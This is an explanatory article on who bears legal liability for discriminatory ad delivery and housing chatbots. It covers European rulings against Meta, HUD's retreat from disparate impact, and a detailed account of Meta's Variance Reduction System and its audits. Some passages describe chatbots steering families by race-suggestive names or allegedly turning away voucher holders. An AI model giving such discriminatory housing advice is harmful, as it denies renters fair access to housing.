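Two European equality bodies have decided who is legally responsible when an algorithm chooses an ad's audience, a question American courts keep postponing. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that Meta had discriminated by sex in showing job ads to Dutch users. Global Witness, a campaign group, had bought job ads without targeting either sex and found that ads for receptionists went mostly to women and ads for mechanics mostly to men. It brought the complaint with Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organization.

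France's Défenseur des droits, an independent public authority that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion in October 2025 after a complaint by Global Witness and two French women's groups. It called the delivery of job ads on Facebook indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, and recommended that Meta correct it.

The two rulings aren't binding and didn't concern housing, but they show how much can depend on the burden of proof. Under European equality law, a claimant who presents facts that suggest discrimination shifts the burden to the defendant, so an outside test showing a large skew may be enough to make the platform explain its algorithm. An American plaintiff with the same test would still have to identify the practice that caused the skew, and usually can't see inside the system before a judge allows the case to proceed.

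### When a model writes the answer

Section 230 is a weaker defense for a chatbot. When a chatbot tells a family that they would be happier in another suburb, that sentence has no outside author, unlike a rental ad written by a landlord. Under the reasoning in *Roommates.com*, a company can lose protection by contributing to what makes the content unlawful, and writing the whole answer is a larger contribution than writing the drop-down menus in that case. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who drafted Section 230, said in 2023 that it should not cover text generated by AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during oral argument in *Gonzalez*.

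A developer could argue that it isn't responsible because the model learned from other people's writing and the user asked the question. This argument is plausible when the model repeats someone else's words, such as "no children" from a landlord's listing. It is much weaker when a chatbot picks four neighborhoods out of forty and writes its own reasons for them.

Even without Section 230 protection, the developer is liable only if the plaintiff shows that it violated a law. The Fair Housing Act's ban on discriminatory statements covers statements about a sale or rental, so it might apply to a chatbot that calls a particular building unsuitable for children. It is less likely to apply to general advice about neighborhoods, which is further from any transaction.

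Intent is another difficulty. Suppose a chatbot gives two people different recommendations when their requests differ only in a name that suggests race. The name caused the difference, which looks like disparate treatment. But the developer may not have wanted the result or known about it, and under HUD's 2026 interpretation unlawful steering requires intent. The Justice Department could accuse Meta of designing algorithms to use protected traits, but that accusation is harder to make against a developer who trained a model on a vast amount of text and never chose race as an input. A plaintiff might therefore need to argue disparate impact, or show that the developer learned of the pattern and did nothing about it.

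A landlord who puts a chatbot on a rental site has a weaker case for denying responsibility. The Supreme Court held in *Meyer v. Holley* (2003) that ordinary rules on liability for agents and employees apply under the Fair Housing Act. Courts may have to decide whether software can be an agent, but a landlord who uses it to announce a rental policy has adopted that policy.

The best-known complaint about a rental chatbot concerned housing vouchers, federal subsidies that help low-income tenants pay private landlords. In 2023 Open Communities, a fair housing group near Chicago, sued the apartment company Harbor Group Management and PERQ, which supplied Harbor's leasing chatbot. The group alleged that the chatbot turned away people who asked about using a voucher. The companies settled in early 2024, so this case too ended without a ruling on the merits.

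The Fair Housing Act doesn't list source of income as a protected trait, so the group argued under federal law that refusing vouchers disproportionately excluded Black renters. Under Illinois law, which has banned discrimination by source of income since 2023, the refusal itself could be a violation, with no need for racial statistics. This difference affects how an auditor should test such a system. If a chatbot rejects every voucher, a paired test by race will find nothing, because a Black tester and a white tester who both mention a voucher will get the same answer. An auditor can detect the rule by sending two requests that differ only in whether the renter has a voucher.

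A software supplier can also face a claim, even when a landlord makes the final decision. In 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts allowed renters to sue SafeRent, which sold landlords scores for screening applicants, on the theory that the scores had an unjustified impact on Black and Hispanic voucher holders. The company settled the next year for about $2.3 million.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

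Many of these claims depend on disparate impact, which the federal government has been trying to abandon since April 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered agencies to eliminate the use of disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". In September 2025 HUD told its staff to concentrate on intentional discrimination. The National Association of Realtors' *HUD Withdraws Fair Housing Guidance Documents* explains that staff must prioritize strong evidence involving a "bona fide purchaser or renter", which suggests that HUD will not pursue cases based on testers. Staff also need approval from political appointees to issue a charge.

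HUD withdrew its 2024 guidance on digital housing ads at the same time, and later said in a public notice that its own staff and outside parties should no longer rely on it. The guidance was never binding, as NLIHC noted, so the withdrawal did not change the Act. But it removed the government's fullest explanation of how a platform could violate the law through ad delivery alone.

In January 2026, HUD proposed repealing the regulation that contains the three-step test. The repeal was still a proposal in August, when HUD reopened the matter and added a plan to remove impact liability from its rules under Title VI, a 1964 law against discrimination by recipients of federal money. The new comment period ended on October 9. Williams (2026) notes in *HUD Proposes to Eliminate Agency's Title VI Disparate Impact Regulations* that HUD would consider only comments on the Title VI changes, although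 it had attached them to the earlier proposal.

HUD gave two main practical reasons for the January proposal. First, since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of a statute, so HUD's version of the test carries no special weight. Second, case law keeps developing, and HUD said its regulation was out of date. HUD also objected that its rules presumed discrimination whenever outcomes differed between groups.

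In August, HUD added a constitutional argument about Title VI. It reasoned that a housing provider that could be liable for unequal outcomes has to study race to know its risk, and then has an incentive to adjust its decisions to make the outcomes look equal. HUD argued that this adjustment may itself be racial discrimination. HUD did not mention Meta, but the argument is relevant to Meta's remedy, which aims to reduce racial differences in who sees housing ads.

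The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comments on HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (2026) reply that the regulation contains no such presumption. The first of the three steps puts the burden of proof on the plaintiff. The alliance also denies that HUD is simply leaving the matter to the courts. Under the Act, HUD "shall" investigate every complaint, and the regulation sets out how HUD's investigators and administrative judges should handle disparate impact complaints. A group of states added that the rule gives the whole country one clear explanation of the standard, according to the Maryland Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brown Joins Coalition Opposing Rollback of Crucial Fair Housing Regulations*.

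The text of the regulation supports the critics on the supposed presumption. HUD is right that judges would interpret the Act for themselves with or without the rule, so repeal would probably change more inside the agency than in court. The National Fair Housing Alliance cites a New York Times report from September 2025 that HUD's fair housing office had already lost 65 percent of its staff and gone from 22 lawyers to 6. HUD had issued four charges that year, down from an average of 35 in earlier years. The case against Meta began with a charge HUD brought on its own initiative, and an office that small is unlikely to start many more like it.

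### What states and private plaintiffs can do

Private plaintiffs can still bring impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court found that right in the statute. They don't need HUD's permission and generally have two years to sue. But the Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private plaintiffs cannot enforce Title VI's impact rules, which left enforcement to federal agencies. If HUD repeals those rules, a tenant could not use Title VI against a public housing authority whose chatbot had an unjustified but unintended effect on Black applicants. She would have to rely on the Fair Housing Act or state law.

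State and local agencies already handle more complaints than HUD. In 2024 they processed 6,758 under a program that HUD helps fund, while HUD processed 1,710, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance. The funding gives HUD some influence over these agencies, and the alliance says HUD has tried to stop the agencies and private groups it funds from handling impact claims. A coalition of states sued in March 2026 over conditions HUD had attached to the program. In September, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced that the states had won relief from those conditions (*AG Campbell Secures Full Victory In Lawsuit Challenging Trump Administration's Attack*, 2026).

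That month, attorneys general from 14 states told residents and businesses in their *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* that disparate-impact liability remains enforceable and that a president cannot repeal it by executive order. State law can also cover more than federal law, as the Illinois voucher rule and the District of Columbia's consumer statute do, but that extra protection depends on where a person lives. If a chatbot turns a renter away because of a voucher, the renter may have a direct claim in Chicago but only a difficult federal claim in a state without a voucher rule.

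Outsiders will also find it harder to see what the federal agencies are doing. HUD and the Justice Department refused to give NFHA their complaint data for its 2026 report, the first refusal since the series began in 1996. HUD also withheld the figures for state and local agencies. NFHA could get the Justice Department's cases from a public website, but it had to leave HUD's out.

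## How Meta's Variance Reduction System works

Ad delivery remained skewed after the 2019 limits on inputs, so in the 2022 settlement Meta also agreed to measure who sees each housing ad and correct the skew by adjusting delivery while the ad runs. Its engineers built the Variance Reduction System to do this. Meta launched the system for American housing ads in January 2023 and had extended it to job and credit ads by October, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Austin, 2023). The court-ordered targets apply only to housing.

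### One ad, from launch to final count

Suppose a landlord advertises an apartment to everyone within 15 miles of the building. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), a paper written for a general audience, describes what happens next:

1. The landlord declares that the ad is for housing, which brings it under the system. Ads for mortgages, homeowner's insurance and home appraisals also count as housing ads.
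2. The ad starts competing in auctions. During the first batch of impressions, the system only records who saw the ad and changes nothing.
3. Meta counts the batch by sex and estimated race, adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy, and compares them with the eligible audience.
4. In each later auction, a trained model called the controller decides whether to raise the ad's bid for that user.
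5. Meta measures the audience again after every batch and gives the controller the updated comparison.
6. When the ad stops running, Meta takes a final measurement to determine how closely the audience matched.

Batch size determines how often the system can correct itself. In Meta's example, a batch is 15 impressions, so an ad with 15,000 impressions gets 1,000 rounds and an ad with 150 gets only ten. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* points out that Meta has not disclosed the real batch size. Each measurement also takes time to reach the controller, so if an ad's delivery surges, many people may see it before the controller gets current figures.

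The system makes the same correction whatever caused the skew. Outside researchers needed paired ads to separate Facebook's predictions from the effects of price and timing. Meta's engineers decided these causes were too hard to separate for each ad, and trained the controller to reduce the skew even if it came from rival bids or chance.

### The two ratios and the gap between them

Meta compares two shares for each group. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the ads, from any advertiser, that the eligible audience saw in the past 30 days:

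eligible ratio = impressions of all ads shown to the group's eligible users ÷ impressions of all ads shown to all eligible users

The delivery ratio is the group's share of this one ad's impressions:

delivery ratio = this ad's impressions shown to the group ÷ all of this ad's impressions

The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

variance = ½ × Σ |delivery ratio − eligible ratio|

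Meta calculates it separately for sex, with two groups, and for estimated race, with four. Suppose the landlord's ad has had 1,000 impressions, and the adjustments have not yet had much effect. The table gives each group's share then and at the end of the ad's run:

| Group | Eligible ratio | Delivery ratio after 1,000 impressions | Difference (points) | Delivery ratio at the end | Difference (points) |
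|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 15% | 25% | +10 | 18% | +3 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 22% | +2 | 21% | +1 |
| White | 55% | 44% | −11 | 52% | −3 |
| Other | 10% | 9% | −1 | 9% | −1 |

After 1,000 impressions, the differences add up to 24 percentage points, ignoring the signs. The formula halves this sum, so the variance is 12 percent. This means 120 of the 1,000 impressions would have had to go to a different group to match the eligible ratios. The sum is halved because it counts each of those impressions twice, once as a surplus in one group and once as a shortage in another. At the end, the differences add up to 8 points and the variance is 4 percent.

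The final figures include the early impressions, which were delivered before the system had corrected much. If the ad ends with 5,000 impressions and 18 percent of them went to Black users, those users received 900. They received 250 of the first 1,000, so they received 650 of the remaining 4,000, or 16.25 percent. That later share is closer to the eligible ratio than the overall 18 percent.

In this example, the correction shifts impressions from Black and Hispanic users to white users. The system is designed to match the eligible audience and does not favor groups that have faced discrimination, so it could shift impressions the other way for another ad.

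### Why frequent users count more

The eligible ratio weights each user by the number of ads that person saw in the past 30 days. Suppose the eligible audience has equal numbers of women and men, but the women saw an average of 60 ads each and the men 40. The eligible ratio for women is then 60 percent. If women receive 60 percent of an ad's impressions, its variance is zero, even though half of the eligible users are men.

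Meta can't show an ad to people who don't open its apps, and it can't know in advance who will, so it uses recent impressions to estimate how many chances it will have to reach each group. If every user had the same weight, the controller would have to compete hard for the men's scarcer ad spaces just to reach an even split.

This choice assumes that people will use the apps next week about as much as they did last month. Meta acknowledges that a major event could bring in an unexpected group of users, and that the system would detect that its target shares were wrong only after the ad had finished. The weighting also does not correct for differences in use. If older Black users log in less often than others, they count for less in the baseline, and eligible users who saw no ads in the past 30 days do not count at all.

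The baseline also depends on the advertiser's targeting. Meta argues that this is reasonable given the limits on targeting housing ads. But if the 15-mile circle around a building is 85 percent white, the system will try to show the ad to an audience that is about 85 percent white. The system can remove skew added during delivery, but it preserves any segregation inside the circle.

Finally, the baseline doesn't account for interest. Some eligible users aren't looking for a home, and one group may be looking more than another. Meta asks whether a platform should still spread an ad evenly, especially if it displaces an ad that would have been more useful to the person. It notes that regulators consider qualifications when they compare hiring outcomes and finances when they compare lending outcomes. The government and Meta nevertheless agreed to use the eligible audience as the baseline. With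 this baseline, they don't have to decide which differences in interest are genuine and which reflect past exclusion, which can't be determined from click records.

### What the controller learns from

The controller is meant to identify users who are likely to belong to an underserved group, without receiving anyone's race or sex as input. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) explains how Meta's engineers trained it.

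The controller has two inputs. One is a list of numbers summarizing the user, which a separate model produces from the person's past activity. The engineers trained that model to predict clicks on ads and left out features that directly state or derive from a protected trait. The other input is the direction of the ad's current gap for each group, without its size. In the landlord's case, this input marks Black and Hispanic users as having had too many impressions and white and other users as having had too few. The controller treats the 2-point surplus for Hispanic users the same as the 10-point surplus for Black users.

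Timmaraju and colleagues trained the controller in a simulator that reran recorded auctions and raised bids at random. The engineers then scored each batch of impressions, adding one point for each impression shown to an underserved group and subtracting one for each shown to an overserved group. For example, if white or other users were underserved, a batch with 10 impressions shown to them and 5 shown to Black or Hispanic users scored 10 − 5 = 5.

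For privacy reasons, the training data contained only the batch's total score, with noise added, and did not show which ten impressions had earned points. The engineers had a neural network estimate a value for each user in the batch and adjusted the network until its estimates added up to roughly the right total. One batch reveals almost nothing about any one person, but over many batches, users with certain patterns of activity appear more often in high-scoring batches, and the network learns to give those patterns a higher value. The finished controller raises the bid when the estimated value is positive.

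The random simulations might have produced more batches in which women were underserved than batches in which men were. To correct for this, the engineers added a mirror image of every batch, with the gaps reversed and the score recalculated, so the controller trained on equal numbers of cases in each direction.

This method works only if the user summaries contain information about race and sex, because otherwise the controller would have no basis for raising the bid for one user rather than another. Meta concedes that the summaries probably correlate with demographic traits, but notes that they also reflect things like the time of day and current events. Weak proxies can combine to reveal a trait, as they did in Special Ad Audiences, and here Meta uses such combinations to reduce skew. Meta could probably correct delivery more accurately by using each person's race directly, but it would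 then be treating individual users differently because of a recorded protected trait.

The engineers trained separate controllers for sex and race and gave each one an equal vote. If the two disagree, the system doesn't raise the bid. Suppose the landlord's ad has also reached too many men. For a man who resembles the white users in the training data, the race controller votes for a higher bid but the sex controller does not, so the bid stays the same. For a woman with similar tastes, both vote for a higher bid, so the system raises it. The engineers also tried giving more weight to whichever trait had the larger gap, but equal votes performed best.

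### How a multiplier changes the winner

The controller's decision becomes a multiplier on the advertiser's side of the auction formula. In the earlier auction example, a $2 bid and a quality score of 0.005 gave the landlord's ad a total value of 0.023 for a user with an estimated action rate of 0.9 percent, and it lost to a rival at 0.028. With a multiplier of 1.4, it wins:

1.4 × (2 × 0.009) + 0.005 = 0.0302

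The smallest multiplier that would have tied the auction is (0.028 − 0.005) ÷ 0.018, or about 1.28. Timmaraju and colleagues used the same calculation to find the multiplier an ad would have needed in each of many past auctions. They then chose a single multiplier for all users, large enough to have put the housing ad first in about 40 percent of those auctions, so an ad with a raised bid still often loses.

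The multiplier can also offset price differences. In the earlier example, a woman missed the landlord's ad because a retailer outbid it. A multiplier of 1.4 would raise the ad's score for her from 0.039 to about 0.053, above the retailer's 0.040.

The engineers tested two versions. The first could only raise bids. But an ad can still win an auction without a boost, which widens the gap if the user belongs to an overserved group. The second version lowers the bid by a fixed multiplier unless the controllers agree to raise it. The multiplier is small enough that it would have put the ad last in about 85 percent of past auctions. With this version, the man in the example would be less likely to see the landlord's ad than if the system had not changed the bid.

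In a two-week test on Meta's live ad system, Timmaraju and colleagues compared both versions with ordinary delivery. They measured how much each version reduced the share of housing ads with a variance above 10 percent:

| Version | Reduction for sex | Reduction for estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 54% | 30% |
| Raises and lowers bids | 76% | 54% |

These reductions are relative, so if 20 percent of ads had been above the limit for race under ordinary delivery, the second version would have left about 9 percent above it. In the simulator, the same version's reductions were 92 percent for sex and 68 percent for race. The engineers attributed the difference between the simulated and live results to the demands of running the system live and to the simulator's imperfect copy of the auction.

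### Measuring race without keeping a record of it

Most users tell Meta their sex, but Meta doesn't ask for their race. It estimates race from surname and postal area using BISG, which outside auditors also use. Once an ad has enough impressions, Meta sends the users' surnames and postal areas to a separate tool, which returns only a total for each racial group, with noise added. Meta adds these totals to the ad's running count and clears the batch, so it never stores an estimated race beside anyone's name.

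Meta places a user in a racial group when the estimated probability is at least 50 percent. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that checks Meta's compliance figures, compared this cutoff with a 60 percent cutoff in *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). It created 10,000 artificial ads and calculated their coverage, the share of ads whose variance stays under a set limit. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, raising the cutoff to 60 percent lowered coverage at the 5 percent limit from 54.1 to 52.2 percent, but raised it at the 10 percent limit from 78.6 to 80.5 percent. Privacy noise may explain part of these differences, because only Meta's calculation, which used the 50 percent cutoff, included it.

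Guidehouse's comparison shows how much the result depends on the cutoff, but it doesn't measure how far either result is from the one that users' actual race would give. Imana and colleagues showed that BISG's errors usually make skew look smaller, so an ad with a variance of 4 percent by estimated race could have a larger variance by actual race.

BISG produces probabilities for six groups, but Meta combines the three smallest (Asian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and multiracial) into "other" because the noise added for privacy would make counts for such small groups unreliable. Opposite errors within the combined group therefore cancel out. If an ad reached too many Asian users and too few Native American users, its variance could still be zero.

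An ad's eligible audience may include millions of people, and Meta can't store the full list for every ad, so each day it draws a sample of about 6,000 eligible users for the comparison. If a group makes up 15 percent of the audience, its share of a simple random sample of that size will usually fall between 14 and 16 percent. Weighting users by their impressions makes the estimate somewhat less precise.

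Guidehouse judged the sample large enough partly because 385 users would give a margin of error of 5 points, a common standard in surveys. That standard is too loose here, since a 5-point error is as large as the stricter variance limit. But Meta's usual sample is more than 15 times that size, and sampling error made its results look only slightly worse. In the artificial data, using Meta's samples instead of the full audience lowered coverage at the 5 percent limit by about 0.6 points for both sex and race, and barely changed it at the 10 percent limit.

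The added noise comes from differential privacy, a mathematical method for releasing totals without revealing much about any one person. Without it, someone who knew an ad's racial totals just before and just after one user saw it could work out that user's estimated race. The noise hides the change from a single impression, but it also makes every total slightly wrong.

Meta adds fresh noise to each batch. The errors partly cancel, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of batches. If the noise typically changes a group's count by 3 in a batch of 15, then after ten batches the count will typically be off by 3 × √10, or about 9.5 impressions, which is 6 percent of the ad's 150 impressions. After 1,000 batches the count will be off by about 95, but that is only 0.6 percent of 15,000 impressions. The controller therefore has fewer chances to correct the delivery of a small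 ad, and less reliable information each time.

The noise can decide whether an individual ad passes. Guidehouse had Meta process the same artificial data 30 times, with new noise each time. One ad's variance ranged from 3.1 to 14.1 percent, so it would have met both limits in some runs and failed both in others. The most stable ad's variance ranged only from 8.25 to 8.29 percent. Across all artificial ads with at least 300 impressions, noise raised coverage by about 0.6 points, partly because Meta replaces any negative count with zero. Guidehouse expected the noise to lower coverage slightly for real ads, because more of them were just under the limits than just over.

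Even perfect measurements of sex and race would cover only part of the Fair Housing Act, which also bans discrimination based on religion, disability and familial status. Meta says there is no widely used method like BISG for estimating these other traits, and that collecting the information directly would raise its own privacy concerns. If an ad reaches few parents, the system will correct that only if adjusting the audience's mix by sex or race happens to bring in more of them.

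### The coverage targets

Meta and the government agreed on targets in January 2023, half a year after the settlement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, the system must run on every housing ad, but only a set percentage of ads has to stay within each variance limit. The targets rose in three stages:

| Impressions per ad | Trait and variance limit | By April 30, 2023 | By August 31, 2023 | By December 31, 2023, and after |
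|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | Sex, 10% | 80.6% | 84.8% | 90.2% |
| At least 300 | Sex, 5% | 68.5% | 73.4% | 78.3% |
| At least 300 | Estimated race, 10% | 69.7% | 74.0% | 80.1% |
| At least 300 | Estimated race, 5% | 48.5% | 52.6% | 56.8% |
| More than 1,000 | Sex, 10% | 82.6% | 87.2% | 91.7% |
| More than 1,000 | Sex, 5% | 73.2% | 79.1% | 84.5% |
| More than 1,000 | Estimated race, 10% | 72.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% |
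| More than 1,000 | Estimated race, 5% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 61.0% |

For example, from the end of 2023, at least 81.0 percent of housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions had to have a race variance of 10 percent or less. The rest could exceed the limit by any amount. The landlord's ad would have exceeded both race limits at a variance of 12 percent, but it meets both at 4 percent.

Chance helps explain why the targets are lower for race than for sex and higher for larger ads. Suppose an ad's delivery is neutral and each impression is an independent random draw from the landlord's eligible audience. After 300 impressions, the average race variance would be about 3.6 percent, because random draws rarely match all four groups' shares exactly. With two equal groups, as for sex, it would be about 2.3 percent. After 1,000 impressions, these averages would fall to about 2.0 and 1.3 percent. A 5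 percent limit therefore leaves a small ad little room for real skew by race, and a target of 100 percent would have been impossible to meet.

Meta had to report its coverage every four months. In 2023 it counted only ads that started and finished within a reporting period, which left out campaigns that ran from one period into the next. From 2024 it counted every ad that finished during the period, regardless of when it started. The final targets applied until the settlement expired in June 2026.

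## What reviews and experiments found about the remedy

Meta met every coverage target in all five published reviews of its Variance Reduction System. An outside experiment confirmed that the system reduces racial skew in ads declared as housing, but found that these ads reached fewer people for the same money. Meta can also meet the targets without showing a housing ad to anyone new.

### What Guidehouse received

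Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta proposed the outside reviewer and paid its fees, but the government had to approve the choice. The reviewer needed expertise in algorithmic fairness and could not have worked for either side on the case. If Meta refused to hand over information the reviewer considered necessary, the dispute could go to court. The reviewer could share information that Meta marked as confidential only with the government. If Meta missed a target, it had to explain why and what it would do about it. Formal dispute resolution was available only after two misses in a row.

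The reviewer, Guidehouse, received one row of data for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions. Each row contained a scrambled ID for the ad, its start and end dates, and Meta's calculation of the ad's variance. It also contained two sets of impression counts by sex and estimated race, one for the eligible audience and one for the ad. The rows did not include data on individual users, the ad's cost or the number of different people who saw it.

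From these counts, Guidehouse recalculated each ad's variance and the share of ads within each limit. For May to August 2024, it found:

| Impressions per ad | Trait and variance limit | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 300 | Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| At least 300 | Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| At least 300 | Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| At least 300 | Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% |
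| More than 1,000 | Sex, 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| More than 1,000 | Sex, 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| More than 1,000 | Estimated race, 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| More than 1,000 | Estimated race, 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

All eight results matched Meta's own figures. Performance had also improved. In its first report, Guidehouse found that 77.2 percent of the larger ads were within 10 percent for race, against a target of 72.2 percent. For the last four months of 2023, Guidehouse reported 82.3 percent, against the final target of 81.0 percent. The 2024 figures aren't strictly comparable, because Meta had changed which campaigns it counted.

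Guidehouse also used its artificial data to check Meta's race estimates. The two companies' totals for each racial group differed by at most about 0.02 percent.

This testing led Meta to discover that, in late 2023, the software that sampled eligible audiences often returned too few users. Between November 24 and December 31, about one sample in ten contained less than three-quarters of the users Meta had requested. Guidehouse estimated that the fault could not have inflated coverage enough to change the verdict. By mid-2024, more than 99.9 percent of ads had samples above the three-quarters mark on every day they ran.

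Guidehouse also checked whether missing impressions affected the results. Meta leaves a user out of the count for sex if it doesn't know the user's sex, and out of the count for race if it can't estimate the user's postal area. In 1.67 percent of the ads from mid-2024, the impression totals for sex and race differed by more than 20 percent. Guidehouse recalculated coverage as if every ad with such a mismatch, or with too small a sample, had failed. Among ads with at least 300 impressions, coverage for race at the 10 percent limit fell from 83.8 to 83.0 percent, still above the target.

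### Why a matching calculation is not a measurement

Guidehouse confirmed that Meta had applied the formula correctly to Meta's own counts, but it could not confirm that the counts were right. If Meta's software recorded that 900 of an ad's 5,000 impressions went to Black users when the true number was 1,250, Meta would send Guidehouse the figure of 900. Both companies would then calculate the same incorrect share, 18 percent instead of 25 percent.

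The artificial data reduce this risk by showing that Meta's methods work on users whose details Guidehouse knows. But Guidehouse had no access to the individual records behind the real counts. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* points out that Guidehouse also didn't buy its own ads to see who received them. There is no evidence that Meta's counts were wrong, but a reviewer who relies on the company's totals would have trouble detecting an error.

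Coverage also doesn't show how much the system changed ad delivery. Some of the 85.5 percent of larger ads that met the limit would have met it under ordinary delivery, and Guidehouse had no comparison group to show how many. The figures also exclude housing ads that Meta failed to recognize as housing ads. The settlement separately required Meta to sample its ads and report such errors to the government and the reviewer.

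### The same ad with and without the system

Basileal Imana, Zeyu Shen, John Heidemann and Aleksandra Korolova made the missing comparison in an external evaluation published in 2025. They ran identical ads in pairs, declaring one as a housing ad and leaving the other undeclared. The declaration should turn the system on, so a difference in who saw the two ads would show the system's effect.

The researchers used six ads. One was for a hair product, which they expected Meta to show mostly to Black women, and another was for golf, which they expected to reach mostly white men. Two were for universities, one was for insurance and one was for a financial product. None was really for housing, because leaving a housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules.

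Each ad had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The researchers uploaded lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and inferred viewers' race from their location. They tested each of the six ads for race and for sex on three audiences, which made 36 pairs. The ads averaged about 1,500 impressions and each received at least 1,100, so all were large enough for the stricter set of targets.

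The system clearly reduced racial skew. Without it, the race variance was above 10 percent in all 18 pairs that tested race. With it, the variance was below 10 percent in all 18 and below 5 percent in 15. The results for sex are less informative because the sex variance was already below 5 percent in 15 of the 18 pairs without the system.

The researchers also ran the hair ad under the labels for jobs and credit, where Meta had no court-ordered targets to meet:

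| How the researchers declared the hair ad | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| No special category | 60–65% |
| Job or credit | 55–60% |
| Housing | 43–44% |

The job and credit labels changed delivery far less than the housing label did, and the variance stayed above 10 percent. This comparison used a single ad on three audiences, so it is weaker evidence than the 18 race pairs. But it suggests that although Meta announced the same system for job and credit ads, the results were not the same. Meta has not published targets for those ads, so an outsider can't tell whether the system was failing or working as Meta intended.

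### Weak points in the experiment

Only Meta knows an ad's eligible ratio, the baseline for calculating variance. The researchers estimated it by averaging the delivery of all the ads that ran with the system on, which gave 42 percent Black and 58 percent white. This method is partly circular, because if the system had pushed every ad toward the wrong target, the average would have been wrong too, and those ads would still have appeared to have little variance.

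A separate check makes a large error in the baseline estimate unlikely. Meta could match a larger share of the white voters on the lists to accounts than of the Black voters. Using Meta's audience size estimates, the researchers calculated that 43 percent of the matched users were Black, almost the same as their baseline estimate. This check counts people, whereas Meta weights them by how many ads they saw, so the true baseline could still differ by a few points.

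The main finding doesn't depend on a precise baseline. With two groups, the variance is the distance between the Black share of impressions and the Black share of the baseline. If the true baseline were 50 percent, the hair ad's variance would fall from 10–15 percent without the system to 6–7 percent with it, a smaller improvement than the researchers estimated.

The researchers also showed the two ads in each pair to different audiences, because ads shown to the same people would have competed with each other in the same auctions. With separate audiences, however, rival advertisers may have been bidding more for one audience than for the other. The researchers reduced this problem by repeating each test on three random audiences. They did not repeat the tests with the Black and white voters' regions reversed, because that would have doubled the cost and earlier studies had found similar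 results either way.

The researchers measured the effect of everything Meta does to an ad declared as housing, which could include more than turning on the system. The system is still the most likely cause of the difference, because they kept the targeting the same and inferred from public statements that the housing label turns the system on.

The ads weren't for housing, so the experiment didn't measure how skewed real housing ads are without the system. The researchers chose some ads because they expected heavy skew, so the system had more to correct than it might with an ordinary rental ad. All the ads were also small, so the experiment didn't test how well the system works on a campaign with a million impressions.

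### Fewer people for the same budget

Across all 36 pairs, the ads declared as housing reached 9.8 percent fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached was 12.0 percent higher. The budget was fixed, so reaching fewer people raised the cost of reaching each one. For example, if $20 reaches 1,000 people without the system and 902 with it, the cost per person rises from 2 cents to about 2.2 cents.

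The way the system adjusts bids may explain why. When it raises a bid, the ad wins auctions it would otherwise have lost, which tend to be more expensive. When it lowers a bid, the ad loses auctions it could have won cheaply. Meta doesn't tell advertisers about these adjustments or what they cost, so a landlord can't see how much of the budget goes toward reaching a more representative audience.

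The extra cost matters most if it leads to leveling down, which makes groups equal only by giving the better-off group less. Suppose an eligible audience is half Black and half white, and an ad reaches 600 Black and 400 white users once each. Its variance is 10 percent. The platform could bring the variance to zero by reaching 500 of each group, or by reaching 400 of each, which takes the ad away from 200 Black users and shows it to nobody new. Both outcomes count equally toward Meta's targets.

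In four of the six pairs that used the hair ad, both groups shrank when the system was on. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other did not gain a similar number. The researchers later corrected their figures for men in this part of the study, which did not change their conclusions. Six small pairs with different audiences can't show how often leveling down happens. The fall in average reach across all 36 pairs is firmer evidence that the system corrects skew partly by shrinking the audience.

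Meta could prevent leveling down by requiring the system to deliver at least as many impressions as an ad would get without the system. Somebody would have to pay for this, and the researchers suggested that Meta could cover part of the cost by changing its auction prices. They cited earlier simulations in which fairness rules for ads risked leveling down unless the rules also kept total impressions at least as high as before.

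### Counting impressions instead of people

An ad can have zero variance even if it reaches far more people in one group than in another. In an example from the external evaluation, a platform shows a housing ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman. If men and women each make up half of the baseline, the variance is zero because each group received half of the impressions.

The same problem can arise in a less extreme form. Suppose an ad is shown once to each of 500 men and five times to each of 100 women. Women get half of the 1,000 impressions but make up only 17 percent of the audience. If Meta calculated variance from reach, using the same half-and-half baseline, the variance would be 33 percent instead of zero.

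The researchers did not find that Meta was meeting its targets this way. But Meta's engineers trained the system to count impressions, which rewards repeating ads. If few women in the eligible audience are online, showing the ad to the same women again reduces the gap as much as showing it to new ones. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer from the advocacy group Upturn, that a fair delivery system should be judged mainly on reach, because a home seeker gains much less from a fifth view than from a first.

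Ebadolahi also notes that the system does nothing about discrimination against people with a particular combination of traits. Suppose an eligible audience has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and an ad goes only to Black women and white men, in equal numbers. Half the impressions go to women and half to Black users, so both variances are zero even though no Black man or white woman has seen the ad.

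### The largest ads can fail

The coverage targets count every ad equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million, so a platform could meet the targets with its small ads while most impressions came from large ads that exceeded the limits.

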